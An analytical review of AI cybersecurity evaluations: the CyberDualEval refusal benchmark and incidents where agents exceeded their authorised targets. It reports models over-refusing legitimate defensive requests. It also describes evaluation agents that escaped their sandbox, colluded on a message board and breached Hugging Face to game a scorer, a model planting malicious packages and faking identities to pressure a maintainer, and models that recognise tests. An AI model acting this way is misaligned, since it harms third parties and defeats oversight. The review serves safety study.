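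Both models also used far fewer tokens when starting from a proof of concept that scored 3 or 4. The score 4 results are nearly true by definition, since such a proof of concept already does most of what an exploit has to do. The score 3 results are more informative, but the evidence is weaker. DeepSeek's three extra successes could easily be chance, while MiMo's seven are more convincing.

At the bottom of the scale, 9 of the 12 flaws had no known working exploit in the test set-up, and neither model produced one. A score of 1 may therefore partly reflect how hard the flaw is to exploit, not just the model's limited ability. This distinction hardly matters for a refusal policy, because the proof of concept gives an attacker little either way.

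### Three scores

The main measure is refusal quality:

refusal quality = share of safe requests accepted + share of risky requests refused − 1

A model that accepts everything scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and so does one that refuses everything or refuses at random. A model that accepts every safe request and refuses every risky one scores 1. A simple rule that accepts all 430 analyses and refuses everything else would accept 430 of the 587 safe requests and refuse all 703 risky ones, for a refusal quality of 430/587 + 1 − 1 = 0.733.

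GPT-6 Astra followed this rule almost exactly. It refused five analyses and every proof of concept and exploit. Its refusal quality of 0.724 was the highest of the ten models tested, although it treated a harmless crash and a working attack alike.

Suppose a model already accepts all analyses and refuses all exploits. If it also accepts a share a of the low-risk proofs of concept and a share c of the high-risk ones, its refusal quality is:

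(430 + 157a)/587 − 273c/703 ≈ 0.733 + 0.267a − 0.388c

Accepting some proofs of concept raises the score only if the model accepts low-risk ones more than about 1.45 times as often as high-risk ones. The highest ratio was 1.10, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Unless a model can distinguish the two kinds much better than that, its developer would get a higher score by making it refuse them all, which would not meet defenders' needs.

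Refusal quality also depends heavily on which proofs of concept count as safe. The same simple rule scores 0.813 if only those with a score of 1 count, and 0.5 if all of them do. Saebo and colleagues sensibly report results for several cutoffs instead of claiming one is correct.

The other two measures use only the 401 requests with checkable answers. Safe utility is the share of safe requests that the model completes correctly, and the threat score is the share of risky requests that it completes correctly. In both, refusing or running out of the five-million-token budget counts as a failure.

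### What the ten models did

Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. They also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones, largely because all five refused every low-risk proof of concept, a category that makes up 27% of the safe requests. Astra refused almost no other safe requests. Opus 5.5, which refused the most safe requests, also refused about half of the analyses, which only require a model to find a flaw and explain it.

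The other two closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, let some risky requests through, with threat scores of 21.6% and 41.4%. Neither was good at distinguishing high-risk requests from low-risk ones. Terra refused 4% of the low-risk proofs of concept and 13% of the high-risk ones. Opus 4.8 refused more of the low-risk ones (93%) than the high-risk ones (76%). One possible reason is that low-risk tasks often involve memory errors, and a filter may associate memory-corruption terms with serious hacking.

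The open-weight models refused almost none of the 1,290 requests. MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash five and GLM 5.3 none. Because these models attempted nearly everything, their safe utility (62% to 68%) was close to their threat scores (59% to 64%). They led on safe utility, which fits the experience of Hugging Face's defenders, who turned to an open-weight model in July. That lead doesn't show that they are more capable than the closed models, which scored zero on every request they refused. Reasoning effort also differed, with the GPT models running at medium and GLM 5.3 at its maximum.

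### Models that won't and models that can't

A threat score is the share of risky requests a model accepts multiplied by its success rate on those requests, so the score is zero if either factor is zero.

An earlier joint score has the same problem. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, gave eight models 20 practice exercises in web security and defined a model's utility as:

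utility = proficiency × (1 − refusal rate)

| Model | Refusal rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 13% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% |

Dividing utility by the share of exercises accepted gives a proficiency of about 85% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5, so nearly all of the gap in their utility comes from how many exercises each accepted. GPT-5.2 and Nemotron have almost the same utility, but GPT-5.2 was good at the exercises and refused them, while Nemotron accepted nearly all of them and failed. Removing the safeguards would therefore turn GPT-5.2 into a competent hacking assistant but add almost nothing to what Nemotron can do. Jones and colleagues also point out that Gemini's high utility implies a higher risk, since it came from a general tendency not to refuse.

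In CyberDualEval, the two Claude models show why the components matter.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk proofs of concept refused | 100% | 75.8% |
| Success rate on the safe requests it accepted | 78.1% | 60.3% |
| Threat score | 0% | 21.6% |

Opus 5.5 is the safer model by threat score alone. But it did better on the work it accepted, so it would probably be the more dangerous model if both lost their safeguards. This is uncertain because every safe request that Opus 5.5 accepted was an analysis, and a model can be better at finding flaws without being better at exploiting them. Measuring its skill at exploits would require a separate test with the safeguards off.

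Safe utility can mislead in a similar way, because it makes Opus 5.5 look much more helpful to defenders than it was across the whole benchmark. Saebo and colleagues write that the model's ability compensates for how rarely it accepts safe requests, but even a 78.1% success rate on the 37.6% it accepted would give a safe utility of just 29%. The published figure is 66.2% when only proofs of concept with a score of 1 count as safe. It is higher because it covers only the 222 safe requests with checkable answers. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 147 of these, all of them analyses. It must therefore have accepted at least 77% of the checkable analyses, but it accepted at most 31% of the others. The checkable analyses direct the model to particular files and ask for a structured report, which may look less suspicious to a filter.

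### What counts as a refusal

Providers' filters and model switches caused 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, so the threat scores measure the products more than the models themselves. The same model might score differently when used by an approved defender with looser safeguards. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's specialized security model, would presumably get a very high threat score because it carries out the security tasks it was built for.

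Nearly every refusal recorded for Opus 5.5 was a switch to an older model, Opus 5. Saebo and colleagues stopped the run when the switch happened and counted it as a refusal. A real customer could have continued with Opus 5, which may have completed some of the risky requests. The zero threat score therefore covers only Opus 5.5's own responses, not those a customer could get from Opus 5 after the switch.

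Some refusals came too late. Astra refused almost immediately in 863 of 865 cases, but Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens before a filter stopped it. In 12 cases, eight from Opus 4.8 and four from GPT-5.6 Terra, the model had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace when the refusal came. If Opus 4.8's threat score excludes its eight cases, counting them would raise the score from 21.6% to about 26.5%. Checking behaviour and results in the same run has the advantage of catching such cases, since a test that measured only refusals would have counted all 12 as safe.

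None of the main tests involved anyone trying to get past the safeguards. A product that refuses 703 straightforward requests may still fail against a determined attacker, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much effort that would take. On a subset of 50 tasks, Saebo and colleagues did add a short, realistic introduction about who the user was and why they were asking, in four versions. The introductions had little effect on three of the five models. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate on risky requests fell from 54.5% to as low as 20.8%. Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but its acceptance rate on safe requests fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, so honest users could be refused more often if they explained themselves.

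### How reliable the labels and scores are

Any two of the three experts gave the same score only 52.5% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.615, below the 0.667 that is a common rule-of-thumb minimum for even tentative conclusions. The experts could ask to see a score suggested by a language model before giving their own, which may have made them agree more than they would have independently.

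The main results depend only on whether a task is labelled low-risk or high-risk, and any two experts agreed on that 82.4% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each expert would be wrong about 10% of the time and the majority label only about 3% of the time. An error rate that low can't explain why the models failed to tell low-risk requests from high-risk ones. The mistakes probably weren't fully independent, because all three experts read the same brief and the same sometimes ambiguous descriptions. But the labels would have to be far less accurate than this to make a model with good judgement appear to lack it. Labelling errors matter more for individual tasks, where a developer shouldn't treat a score of 2 or 3 as settled.

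The labels also describe the tasks rather than the models' answers. The experts imagined the simplest possible proof of concept, but a model may produce something more dangerous than the task required. Saebo and colleagues suggest grading the answers themselves in future, but this would take much more work because a model answers differently each time.

Each request ran only once. The threat scores rest on 162 risky requests, so a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points. That margin leaves the order of the three open-weight models uncertain, but it is too small to explain the gap between them and the models that scored zero. A single attempt also understates what a willing model could do for an attacker who retries. Starting every stage afresh can understate it too. When GPT-5.6 Terra could carry its earlier work into the next stage, its threat score on the 50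 tasks rose by 6 points and its safe utility by 1.7.

### Earlier tests of compliance and false refusal

*CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests from Meta (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), already measured both kinds of refusal error. It defined the false refusal rate as the percentage of harmless requests that a model refuses because it mistakes them for dangerous ones. It measured this rate with harmless requests that sound suspicious, and compared it with how often the same models refused to help with attacks. Several models falsely refused less than 15% of the harmless requests, but CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. On average, models complied with 28% of the harmful requests, down from 52% in the first version of the tests, though the two averages cover different models.

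Since the share of safe requests accepted is 1 minus the false refusal rate, refusal quality is the rate of correct refusals minus the rate of false ones. CyberSecEval 2 had already plotted those two rates against each other. CyberDualEval mainly adds the graded middle category and the checks on whether answers work. In the older test of attack requests, another language model judged whether a response complied, so a broken script could count as help. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had measured both compliance and accuracy on the same questions, but without separate sets of safe and risky requests.

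*PurpCode* (2025), which trains models to write safer code, tests for false refusal with CyberSecEval's 750 harmless requests and adds 589 short coding requests that contain security keywords but nothing objectionable.

Real requests are better evidence of what defenders experience. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused much more often for some important jobs, such as securing a system's configuration (43.8%) and analysing malware (34.3%), but never refused to analyse logs. When students said they had permission, the models refused 21.8% of requests, compared with 11.6% when they didn't. Opus 5.5 reacted similarly to CyberDualEval's introductions, although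 the models in the competition study date from 2024.

Comparing the 12.2% with CyberDualEval's 28% to 62% doesn't show that newer models refuse more, because the competition included plenty of routine work, whereas every task in CyberDualEval is about finding or demonstrating a flaw. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals. To estimate how often a model would fail to help, a security team would have to weight the results by the kinds of work the team does.

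Refusal rates are generally hard to compare. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen collections of requests for malicious code, ranging from 100 to 12,662 requests. None came with a standard statistic for how well judges agreed on what counted as a refusal. Technical faults can also distort the figures. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) withdrew a reported refusal rate of 42% for a Claude model because the supposed refusals were really failures of an overloaded service. CyberDualEval counts refusals more carefully, recording one only when the provider returns a policy message or switches models, or when the model gives an agreed refusal signal.

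### Whether generated code is secure

Several benchmarks score generated code for function and security together, but they measure a different risk, that a model writes insecure code for an honest user and somebody else attacks it. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six coding agents 450 tasks based on 150 real flaws, with instructions that never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and then tried to attack it. The agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that both worked and resisted attack for only 16.4% to 25.1%. These rates don't apply to everyday programming, because every task centres on a place where real software had a flaw, and Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases. On the 105 C and C++ tasks in SecureVibeBench, the best agent wrote correct and secure code 23.8% of the time, according to *The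 Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). BaxBench likewise gives full credit for a web application only if it passes its functional tests and no exploit succeeds, according to *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026). Scoring security alone would be useless, since a program that does nothing resists every attack. But a joint score can hide why a model failed, so *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) recommends also reporting the two components separately. *DualGauge* (2025) reports separate rates for code that works, code that is secure and code that is both.

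## Incidents and tests in which models exceeded their authorised targets

Refusal tests measure how a model responds when somebody asks for help with an attack. They don't cover attacks that nobody requested, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. A rough estimate of that risk looks much like the one for misuse:

unauthorised breaches = runs × propensity × success rate

Developers sometimes run a model tens of thousands of times at once. Even if a model tries to go beyond its authorised targets in only one run in a thousand, 50,000 runs would produce about 50 attempts, and a more capable model would succeed at more of them.

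### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Both models ran without the classifiers that screen customers' requests.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent had an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but the environments shared an internal server that supplied software packages. From 8 July, agents left each other messages on this server. They also exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to get online, where they found login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users.

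Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used these tokens, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run commands on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets. They also took production credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved and Sol for the rest.

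OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority ever used the board. Of the 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. A test that runs each agent alone would miss this behaviour, because how likely an agent is to join an attack may depend heavily on what other agents are doing.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later, without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system, and wrongly suggests that the model behind it was either a jailbroken commercial one or an unrestricted open-weight one. The company found no tampering with its public models or datasets. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and reported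 the attack to the police. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over five days.

### Why the agents attacked

ExploitGym's instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Some of its tasks appear impossible under that rule. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

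OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues, who analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, say the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden text that proves success, but they believed this scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't earned. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

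The second account seems better supported because it explains why the agents kept going after they had the answers. It is also more worrying, since a developer can keep answers off the internet, but agents looking for clues about a scorer may attack any system they imagine is connected to it.

Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, partly to help the other agents. OpenAI traces some of this to training, which had rewarded the research model for cheating and for probing its environment. Both behaviours became more common as training went on. Agents were also more likely to use the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer, so the longer reasoning that makes a capability test more accurate also made this test more dangerous.

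The investigation has some weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so their account may be too charitable. Agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious. OpenAI paid them no fee but gave them free use of its models and could redact non-public information.

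### Missed warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In May, an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym, but the on-call responders advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic crashed the package server, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. The company took the server offline, fixed the flaw and restarted its cyber evaluations two days later.

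OpenAI didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. An alert on 19 July concerned agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and staff connected the two events the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI then stopped the evaluation, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model. By the time Hugging Face locked the agents out, the attack had mostly died down because many agents had stopped running at the same moment on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why they stopped, so OpenAI's containment can't be credited with limiting the damage.

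OpenAI argues that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. That is plausible, but most of the agents ran on a model with no production version. An assessment done only before public release would not have covered that model.

### Other evaluations that reached real systems

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 made a malicious package and uploaded it to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and that the package ran on 15 systems.

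AISI found a similar problem in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges, with the providers' cyber classifiers switched off. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
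|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. It proposed a harmful change to a public open-source project, then invented several identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

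A gap as large as 9 runs in 43 against 1 in 35 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI says that Sol, for example, used an access token left behind by another company's agent. The table is therefore weaker evidence of how the models compare than it appears to be.

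In another case, Irregular told some OpenAI models that they had no internet access and asked them to attack a fictional target. But a configuration error had left the test connected to the internet, and the target's name happened to match a real website. One model broke into the real site through a basic flaw, apparently believing the site was part of the exercise. The model had good reason to think it was following instructions, so this was not disregard for limits, and a better-behaved model might have done the same.

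The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other such incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log them systematically and to have outsiders investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

### How capability testing creates risk

OpenAI, AISI and Irregular were all measuring cyber capability with some safeguards lowered, so they were running some of the world's most capable hacking agents under looser restrictions than any customer gets.

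Evaluators have to choose a model's containment before they know how capable the model is. If they base that choice on the previous model's results, the containment will be weakest, relative to the model, just after a jump in capability. AISI admits to a version of this mistake. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

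Impossible tasks make the problem worse. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the range. However, agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed, so fixing the tasks wouldn't be enough to prevent this.

When evaluators switch off a model's refusals, they can still isolate the network, watch the agents and stop a run at the first sign of trouble. These safeguards don't hide what the model can do inside the test. AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls to its ranges. It will also require evaluators to justify internet access, which it used to grant by default. Evaluators can still measure capability separately from risk, but somebody has to judge the risk of the test before it starts.

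### OpenAI's honeypot tests

Incidents are a poor way to compare models because they happen under different conditions. Controlled propensity tests give each model the same opportunity to exceed its authorised targets and count how often it does.

In OpenAI's honeypot test, which used planted targets, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of exceeding its authorised targets was 56% and GPT-6 Astra's was zero. Astra still solved some of the assigned tasks legitimately, so its zero rate was not simply the result of giving up.

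Two days after publishing these results, OpenAI gave a different figure for Sol in its launch announcement for Astra. It reported that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra 0%, in what appears to be the same evaluation. OpenAI may have changed the set of tests or what it counted as a violation. The eight-point difference could also be chance, since there were only about 100 tests each time. Sol does far worse than Astra on either figure.

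The number of tests matters more for Astra's result of zero attempts, but OpenAI's original post doesn't include it. If Astra made no attempts in 100 tests, its true rate could be as high as 3%. With 1,000 tests, the upper limit would be about 0.3%.

OpenAI also has honeypot results for its specialised security models, with failure rates of 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber and 0.07% for GPT-6 Cyber. The second figure probably comes from a large sample, because a single failure gives a rate of 0.07% only if there were at least 1,300 tests. The rate still isn't negligible, since 50,000 runs would produce about 35 attempts.

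GPT-5.6-Cyber's 5.51% is hard to reconcile with Sol's 56%, because GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of Sol that OpenAI trained to refuse less often. The test conditions probably differed. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using its production harness and standing instructions could cut a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original rate, which would reduce 56% to less than 0.6%. A honeypot rate therefore describes a model in one set-up, and changing the set-up can affect the rate as much as changing the model.

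The honeypot test is also harder to interpret because OpenAI knew what had gone wrong at Hugging Face when it trained Astra. A model may learn to leave bait alone in situations like those in its training without becoming more careful elsewhere. Six days after release, OpenAI added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explaining how the test relates to training and warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't show the model is reliable in other settings.

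### AISI's supply-chain simulations

AISI tested whether Astra would attack open-source projects as Mythos 5 had, this time in a simulation. In the setup Socket describes, Astra received difficult cyber challenges on which earlier attempts had failed, and it seemed to have internet access by accident. Other AI models generated the result of every command, so nothing Astra did could reach a real network.

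When the instructions didn't address internet use, Astra attacked simulated projects outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It wrote malicious contributions, created fake identities and sometimes made useful contributions first to gain the maintainers' trust. It attacked such projects in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when the instructions prohibited internet access.

AISI looked more closely at a subset of runs it had selected as more likely to produce violations. Astra considered the limits of its task in all of them and asked for permission in 81%. But in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that they were automated.

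A new AISI evaluation, published on 28 September, found that Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, even if each model had only 50 runs. The difference between 29.2% and the earlier 12% for Astra is also too large to be chance, so the two evaluations must have differed in their scenarios, settings or version of Astra.

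### Why Astra looks safer on one test and worse on another

| Test | What the evaluators counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's honeypots, first figures | Attempts on planted targets | 56% | 0% |
| OpenAI's honeypots, launch figures | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI's simulation, internet use not addressed | Attacks on outside projects | n/a | 60 of 499 |
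| AISI's simulation, internet use prohibited | Attacks on outside projects | n/a | 2 of 500 |
| AISI's September evaluation | Unrequested supply-chain attacks | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's simulation of office coding tasks | Flags for more serious misbehaviour | 73 flags | 34 flags |

One likely reason for the disagreement is that some instructions set clearer limits than others. OpenAI says it trained Astra to respect explicit restrictions, which is consistent with AISI's finding that a plain prohibition cut violations thirtyfold. When the instructions didn't say whether something was allowed, Astra often acted as if it were. If so, a user who states what is off limits would see a much safer model than one who assumes it is obvious.

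Another possible reason is that the tests count different things. OpenAI's honeypot test counts attempts, so a clumsy attack scores the same as a skilful one. The Next Web's figures count only completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 35% of runs, and Astra completed 83% of its attempts while Sol completed 18%. Their scores would be about 29% and 6%, although they were equally willing. A rate like this is closer to a measure of risk than of propensity. To learn whether Astra is also more willing, AISI would have to count failed attempts too.

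The targets also differ. Attacking a test's own security infrastructure and deceiving the maintainer of an outside project are different kinds of misconduct, and training against one may do little about the other. OpenAI's simulation of everyday work also showed that types of misconduct don't always rise and fall together. Over about 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received fewer than half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but more for searching for credentials. Astra's flagged actions included using a service's login to read colleagues' messages.

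The 34 flags amount to about one task in 1,600. That estimate is useful to a company planning to give Astra similar work, but it is weak evidence of how Astra behaves when a task is nearly impossible and a forbidden method is available. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the system card, rejects broad claims about alignment that rest on flag counts from mundane tasks. I agree with that objection, though a lower rate of serious misbehaviour in ordinary use still has value.

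Astra seems safer than Sol when the limits are explicit or the work is routine, but more dangerous when the limits are vague and the task is a difficult attack. These results do not support a single ranking, and an average across both kinds of test would depend mostly on how many of each the evaluators chose to run.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these results are less reliable if the model knows it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. These figures probably underestimate its awareness, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Socket reports that Apollo also recorded low rates of misbehaviour, but said these weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

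A model's awareness that it is being tested can bias the results in either direction. A model that recognises a honeypot may leave it alone because it expects to be watched, in which case Astra's 0% understates the risk. AISI's rates overstate the risk if models attacked because they recognised a simulation and thought nobody could get hurt. AISI reports that Astra often suspected its environment was simulated, sometimes after noticing real mistakes in it.

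Astra attacked in 60 of AISI's 499 runs, or 12%, but its attack rate when it took the targets to be real could be very different. Suppose it recognised the simulation in half of the runs. Its attack rate in the other half could be anywhere from zero, if all 60 attacks came from runs in which it recognised the simulation, to about 24%, if none did. Evaluators could narrow this range by reporting the rate separately for runs in which the model voiced suspicion, or by making the simulation more convincing and checking whether the rate changes. AISI is running follow-up experiments on the question.

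Real incidents also leave some doubt about whether models knowingly attack real targets. AISI is still unsure when Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. But a model that attacks only when it believes the targets are fictional can still do damage if it is mistaken. AISI has seen other models declare a real environment simulated before taking unauthorised action, and the website in Irregular's test was also real.

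## Misuse and defence observed in the field

Canada, the European Commission and the UK all reported AI-assisted attacks on their own systems in late 2026. British and Canadian officials say attackers mostly use AI to exploit familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply. The best models can do much more than this in tests. Defenders have used similar models to find hundreds of new flaws, but these discoveries protect people only after someone writes and installs the fixes.

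### The GTG-1002 campaign

The most detailed public account of misuse is Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002, its name for a group that it believes worked for the Chinese state. According to the report, the group used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded.

Human operators chose the targets and built a harness that divided the campaign into small technical tasks. Claude scanned networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploit code, tried stolen logins and sorted the data it collected. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that the operators stepped in at four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude reported obtaining logins that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

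Anthropic could estimate how much of the work Claude did because the group used Anthropic's own service, which recorded the group's requests. Victims rarely have evidence this good. But Anthropic chose what to publish and released few technical details that outsiders could check. The estimate also doesn't measure how much Claude contributed to an intrusion's success. If an intrusion succeeded because of the few decisions the operators made, Claude mostly saved them time.

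A short time horizon is weak evidence that a model can't contribute to a long attack. In Peters's first study, the best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of six minutes on hacking tasks. An espionage campaign takes far longer than that, but the harness split this one into pieces that Claude could handle.

### Attacks on government systems in late 2026

The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) quotes spokesperson Thomas Regnier calling it "an AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available tool. He named neither the tool nor the attacker.

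An EU official told Politico that the tool used in the attack on the European Commission was ARTEX, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*. The official said CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had identified it. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026) describes ARTEX as a Chinese penetration-testing tool that communicates with several AI agents and can connect to large language models. According to an FBI notice, various attackers have used it against organisations worldwide since at least August 2026. Its original repository disappeared in October after reports of misuse, but copies are still available.

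ARTEX is a harness, so identifying it doesn't identify the model the attackers used. They may have connected it to a commercial model, in which case the developer's safeguards failed to stop them, or to an open-weight model, which may have had no working safeguards. It is unclear from public accounts which kind they used, so the attack can't show whether restrictions on commercial models work.

The attack disrupted the Commission's personnel and medical-expenses systems for about ten days, in part because the Commission took several applications offline as a precaution. Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting "Commission staff as a whole", which does not rule out a breach affecting some of them.

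Public evidence is thinner for the November attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited "the speed and nature of the activity", then said the government was confirming an AI-enabled attack. Downing Street said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI. Burnham didn't say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

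Speed is weak evidence of AI involvement because ordinary scripts are fast too. Signs of adaptation, such as an intruder reading an unfamiliar error message and changing its next command within seconds, would be more convincing. The government may have such evidence and be withholding it while it investigates. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions against treating the assessment as a completed forensic finding.

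Canada disclosed the most concrete loss, a breach of its foreign ministry's export-permit system, which the ministry discovered on 25 November. BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada's military export system, government says* reports that the breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents. The foreign minister said the wider activity on government networks "appears to be" the work of attackers using AI-enabled tools, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). The government said that many of the techniques and vulnerabilities are well known, and that AI helps attackers find and use them faster. It did not link the activity to the attacks in Europe.

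Victims can easily misjudge what is behind an attack, as Hugging Face did in July when it guessed wrongly about which kind of model had broken in. BetaKit reports that in early October the research organisation Transluce warned Canada of an apparent attempt by an AI system to breach the country's national library and archives. Such a case could be misuse or an agent exceeding its task, and nobody can tell which without knowing who was running the system.

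### Whether attacks have become more common

The NCSC reports a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Many involve what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, harnesses that let a model plan an attack, run conventional hacking tools and adapt to the results. According to IBTimes UK, the NCSC found that these attacks differed from earlier ones in speed, persistence and cost, but exploited no new weaknesses and gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked.

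This description resembles OpenAI's High level of capability more than its Critical level. The field evidence fits two explanations for this. Models that can develop zero-day exploits or break into hardened targets in tests may be too hard for attackers to obtain in a form without safeguards. Attackers may also have little reason to pay for zero-days while so many organisations leave old flaws unpatched.

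A rise in attacks is hard to measure without a total count. The NCSC's latest annual figures cover the year to 31 August 2026. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 required its support and 80 were nationally significant. The figures don't separate AI-assisted attacks from others, and they end just before the rise the NCSC describes.

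The NCSC's review for the previous year counted 429 incidents that needed support, 204 of them nationally significant. By this count, nationally significant incidents fell by about 60% in a year when models became much better at hacking. A change in how the agency classifies incidents could explain some of the fall, and so could better defences. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that harm rises automatically with capability, at least within a year.

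Reports of AI-assisted attacks depend on several things besides the number of attacks:

reported AI-assisted attacks = actual attacks × share detected × share recognised as AI-assisted × share disclosed

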